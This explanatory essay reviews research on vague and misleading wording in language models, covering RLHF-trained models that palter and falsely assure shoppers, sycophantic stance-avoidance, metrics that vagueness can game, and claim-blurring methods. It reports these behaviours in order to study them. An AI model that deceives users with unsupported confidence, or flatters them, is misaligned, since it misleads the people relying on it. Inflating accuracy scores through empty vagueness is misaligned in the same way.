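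Visible gaps could still affect trust by seeming candid. When Do and Geyer interviewed people about how to mark deleted text, one said it "makes sense to inform readers that something has been removed." If some readers take the dots as a sign of honesty and others take them as a warning, the two reactions could cancel out, which would also produce equal trust in the removed and blurred versions.

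A study could test this by showing readers three versions of the same filtered biography. The first would leave out the false claims without marking the gaps, the second would mark the gaps with dots, and the third would say that the system had removed claims it could not verify. Readers should trust the first version least if they see the dots and the statement as candid, and most if they see them as warnings.

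## How training and scoring can make models vague

Measurements of models give mixed evidence on whether training makes them vague. Training two small models on people's approval made them more evasive, but it also made them assert far more things they had no evidence for. In other research, raters marked down answers that sounded unsure. The scoring method matters too, because some accuracy scores improve when an exact date is replaced with "the twentieth century".

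### Four kinds of misleading wording

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for four forms of it in the answers of language models:

- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
- Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
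- Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no content.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Weasel words come closest to blurring. Paltering is more like removal, since it works by leaving something out.

OpenAI's o3-mini model did the scoring. To check its scores, the researchers had people judge 30 answers, with ten people assigned to each combination of answer and form. The people barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

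The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on weasel words for 83% of answers, but the paper reports a chance-corrected score of only 0.21, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement. The judge did much better on unverified claims, with 90% agreement and a corrected score of 0.80. It always matched the majority when at least 80% of people agreed, but those were presumably the easy cases.

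The judge's instructions also listed "might", "could" and "some" as typical weasel words. An honest answer about an uncertain matter needs such words, so a high score for weasel words may partly reflect proper caution.

### What changed after training on approval

Liang and colleagues compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that raters like. In the main test, a simulated shop, customers could see only the prices and asked an AI assistant which products had a feature they needed. The assistant had a list of each product's features, sometimes with gaps.

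All four forms became more common after training, in the shop and on two other sets of questions. The table shows how much the share of answers containing each form rose, apparently in percentage points.

| Form | Shop | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

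Satisfaction rose as well. After training, more than 80% of the answers in the shop got the top rating.

In one exchange, a customer wanted a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but the assistant had no information about HDR for any of the three sets. Before training, Llama-3-8b guessed that one set might have it, but said it was not certain and suggested checking the product page. After training, it said two of the sets were "likely to have HDR capability", which sounds like a careful estimate but had no basis.

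Weasel words rose least of the four forms in the shop. The larger change was that Llama-3-8b more often gave false assurance instead of admitting ignorance. When it had no information about a feature, it acknowledged this 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards, while the share of cases in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 21% to 85%. Even when its list showed that the feature was missing, it claimed the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards.

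The model had apparently not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues asked it directly whether a product had the feature, and used the probability of a "yes" as an estimate of its belief, *p*. They then compared this with *y*, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

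where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 means that they are closely linked, which is also true of a consistent liar. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, hurt customers more than vague qualifiers did, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after training. Vague qualifiers were associated with slightly worse purchases before training, but the researchers found no significant effect afterwards.

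The researchers measured the same models before and after training, so this is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more misleading. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, because both models were small and are now old, and because the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, before a customer could discover that the television lacked HDR. Training on ratings collected a month after the purchase might produce a different result.

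### Answers that avoid taking a stance

A model can also be vague about its opinion. Li, Menon and colleagues tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (August 2026). They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to comment on Reddit posts by an unnamed person, then sent each model the same posts as if the user had written them. Another model, GPT-4.1, classified the stance of each response, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

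The models were less critical when the post came from the user. On posts about personal conflicts, they dropped 28% to 46% of their earlier judgments that the writer had behaved badly. On a set of 400 unpopular opinions, they often took no stance. GPT-5 took no stance on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with and 17.6% of those it had rejected.

Telling the models that the user had recently felt sad, angry or lonely usually made them more evasive. For opinions that GPT-4o had rejected, the share of responses with no stance rose by 63 percentage points when the user was described as angry, though this figure is based on only about 38 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed on these posts.

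Li and colleagues read the responses that took no stance and found that all the models tended to engage with the least contested part of a post. For example, when one user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, models replied that "online discussions can become heated", which is true but does not address whether the accusation was fair. Some responses instead restated the opinion, comforted the user or asked a question. The researchers do not report how common each type of response was.

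The two conditions may differ partly because the researchers asked for comments on the stranger's post but sent the user's post without any request. It can be reasonable not to judge an opinion when nobody has asked. The effect of the user's mood is harder to explain this way, because the user's post came without a request whether or not the mood was mentioned. But the study did not compare models before and after training, so it can't show that training caused the habit.

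### Raters who dislike doubt

If raters prefer specific and confident answers, training on their ratings should make models less vague. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found some support for this in models from 2023 and earlier. They studied a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings and then scores answers during training. On questions about capital cities, plain answers scored an average of 4.03, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86.

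The human ratings behind that reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Consistent with this, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards.

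*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that instructions for rating chatbots and factual answers often tell human and AI judges to favour specific responses. Readers may favour them even without such instructions, since the older studies of human estimates found that people often prefer a precise but wrong estimate to a vague but correct one.

These findings are compatible with the results from the shop, because a vague claim can still sound confident. When raters punish hedges, a model can avoid the penalty by stating an exact year or by giving a decade. The exact year should score better if raters like detail and rarely check it, while the decade is safer if they check carefully. None of these studies varied how carefully raters checked, so this explanation is untested.

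### An accuracy score that vagueness improves

*FActScore*, the source of the biographies in the IBM experiment, scores a text by the share of its claims that are true. This works reasonably well for comparing ordinary drafts, but a system can raise its score just by making its claims vaguer.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) showed this with several models that rewrote claims to be less specific, all of which raised the score. One rewrite changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate". The new claim is very hard to refute but gives the reader almost no information.

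To detect this, a score must also measure how much detail remains. Goren and colleagues do so by asking how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

For a claim about a person, *E* is the set of all people and *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of people for whom the claim would be true. A claim that is true of everyone scores 0. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

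The same formula works for dates. In an invented example, a model gives ten exact years, all in the twentieth century. Six are right, and the other four are wrong but in the right decade. If the answer could be any year in the past thousand, a correct exact year scores 1, a correct decade 0.67 and a correct century 0.33.

| Version of the answer | Claims that are true | Detail retained | True detail |
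|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Four wrong dates deleted | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Four wrong dates changed to decades | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| All ten dates changed to "the twentieth century" | 100% | 33% | 33% |

A score that counts only true claims rates the last three versions equally, although the last one leaves out most of what the model got right. If the decades were in any doubt, the score would favour giving only the centuries. Training on this score alone would therefore reward making every claim vague. These papers do not show that any company trains its chatbots this way.

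Tests with short answers often discourage vagueness. They compare each answer with one reference, so "the 1950s" may count as wrong if the reference is 1953. Jiang and colleagues had to change the grading instructions for one such test so that it would accept vaguer answers.

### Methods that blur doubtful claims

In the biography experiment, Do and Geyer used human labels and manual editing to make false claims vaguer. Three newer methods try to do this automatically, and they differ mainly in how they find the claims to change.

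Conformal linguistic calibration, the method of Jiang and colleagues, relies on how much a model's answers vary. They asked a small Llama model the same question 100 times and grouped the answers. The method starts with the most common answer, then adds others that are close to it. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, it adds 2019 before 2016. For each larger group, GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim that covers every answer in it.

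Goren and colleagues' selective abstraction method is for longer texts. The model splits its answer into atomic facts and assigns a confidence rating to each. For doubtful facts, it also writes and rates a series of increasingly vague versions, the last of which makes no claim. The method keeps the most specific version that passes a chosen confidence threshold, and the model combines the results into a new text.

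Claim-level specificity control compares each claim with outside evidence. The method in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can keep a claim as it is, make it vaguer or remove it. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports the exact and vaguer versions. If the evidence shows that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the method can drop the year and keep the city.

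### What the guarantees cover

Conformal linguistic calibration comes with a statistical guarantee. Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose λ, the share of the model's sampled answers that a claim must cover. The guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *R* is the error rate, ε is the highest error rate the user will accept, and α is the permitted risk that the guarantee fails. On new questions from the same two collections, accuracy stayed within the promised range.

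This guarantee holds on average over similar questions, so it does not apply to any single answer. It also does not ensure that answers are useful, because the grading accepts any true claim, even a nearly empty one.

Goren and colleagues prove a similar result for selective abstraction. For each claim in a set, they find the lowest confidence threshold at which the method's output is true. They then choose a threshold high enough for the desired share of claims. With high probability, the error rate on new claims will be within a set margin of the target.

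The proof assumes that the new and old claims are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Claims from one biography probably tend to be right or wrong together, so this assumption may not hold exactly. In tests, the error rate was usually near the target. It stayed roughly on target when the researchers chose the threshold using one set of questions and applied it to another, though the results were worse.

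Huang and colleagues accept a pair of thresholds only if, at 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of the claims shown would lack support. This is not a full guarantee, because they compare many pairs on the same data and keep the one that performs best, which may have passed partly by luck. They describe the procedure as a conservative rule.

### How much detail the methods keep

A biography of the film director George Cukor by the open model gpt-oss-20b shows the trade-off in selective abstraction. The original version was mostly false.

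| Confidence required | False claims | Detail retained | What the text says about his death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 100% | He died on August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
| 75 out of 100 | 38.2% | 68.2% | He died on August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
| 98 out of 100 | 16.7% | 17.9% | "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult" |

Cukor died in 1983. The wrong date remained at the middle setting because the model had high confidence in it. The strictest setting removed the date, but the sentence it left would be useful to almost no one, and one claim in six was still false at that setting.

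Blurring did better than deletion overall. For five models, Goren and colleagues plotted the share of false claims against the detail retained and compared the areas under the curves, where smaller is better. On average, the area was 21% smaller for blurring than for deletion on biographies and 13% smaller on other subjects.

Huang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they tested their method on 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4, a stronger model. To measure detail, they counted an exact claim as 1, a vaguer one as 0.6 and a deleted one as 0.

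| Treatment | Claims with support | Detail retained | Supported detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Doubtful claims deleted | 98.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Blurring or deletion, preset thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Blurring or deletion, calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

The calibrated version kept only about one point more detail than deletion did because, by the paper's totals, it deleted 620 claims and blurred only about 260. Better detection would not have changed this much. About 900 of the original claims lacked support, and only about 250 of those had a vaguer version that was supported. The rest were presumably too wrong to fix by making them one step vaguer.

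Whether blurring makes an answer more useful seems to depend on how good the original was. Goren and colleagues had AI judges compare 100 pairs of original and blurred answers without telling them which was which. The judges preferred the blurred version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. Among gpt-oss-20b's answers, the blurred version won 15 to 1. Among those from GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, the original won 12 to 3, often because both versions were about equally correct and the original contained more information. One person also judged 30 pairs and agreed with the AI majority on 25.

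### Reporting what blurring removed

If blurring helps weak models most, it can also do the most to hide their weakness. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could "make weak systems appear trustworthy through vagueness alone". They propose that developers report three figures together: the share of displayed claims that are supported, the detail retained, and the detail that is both retained and supported.

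These figures would have been useful in the biography experiment, where 43% of the claims were false. Removing the false claims would score about 100% for accuracy but only 57% for retained detail, while blurring them would score about 100% for accuracy and 83% for retained detail.

The 83% is inflated, however, because every vaguer claim counts as 0.6 no matter how vague it is, so "in the 1950s" gets the same score as "on a day that is not a common birthdate". Goren and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, but it depends on how complete Wikidata is.

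None of the three figures measures the system's accuracy. A blurred text that keeps 83% of its detail could come from a model that got 43% of its claims wrong, or from a much better model that needlessly blurred many true claims. To tell which, a user would also need to know how many claims were true before editing. Huang and colleagues publish that number for their own tests, and a company could do the same for its product.

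### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, but Anthropic is more explicit about vagueness. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to generally avoid being deliberately vague, and notes that a model can openly decline to answer instead. Anthropic also counts creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing as deception, which would cover paltering.

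In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. OpenAI also says a model should either do its best on a request or make clear how its answer falls short, and should express uncertainty when the uncertainty ought to affect what the user does.

The Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst as confidently right, right with a hedge, no answer, wrong with a hedge, and confidently wrong. The ranking has no separate category for vague but true answers, so a model could treat an answer like "the twentieth century" as confidently right. The rule about withholding information would still apply if the vagueness hid something important.

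Both documents state what the companies want, which is not evidence of how their models behave. Neither rules out an imprecise answer when the model can't support a more precise one.

### Honest coarseness and concealment

A coarse answer is honest if it is as specific as the evidence allows. If the only surviving record of the architect's move is a letter showing that he emigrated in the 1950s, "in the 1950s" is the best possible answer, and an exact year would be a guess. The shop assistant's "likely to have HDR capability" does not meet this standard, because the assistant had no information about HDR and used vague wording to give the customer a reason to buy.

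The blurred biographies fall somewhere between these cases. "Another country in the 1950s" is a fair statement about the architect, but it hides the model's original mistake.

Vague wording also gives no sign of doubt. In a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the openings of AI answers and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty. The openings contained no facts, precise or vague, but the result suggests that people assume an answer is confident when it doesn't hedge.

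A few extra words can prevent this: "He emigrated in the 1950s, but I couldn't confirm the exact year." The answer is no more specific, but the reader now knows what the model couldn't confirm. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made an answer less specific, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

A user can also ask for the missing year. If the first answer was honestly imprecise, the system should reply that it has no reliable evidence for a year. If it gives a date it had already rejected, or another vague phrase, the original wording was probably hiding a gap in its knowledge.
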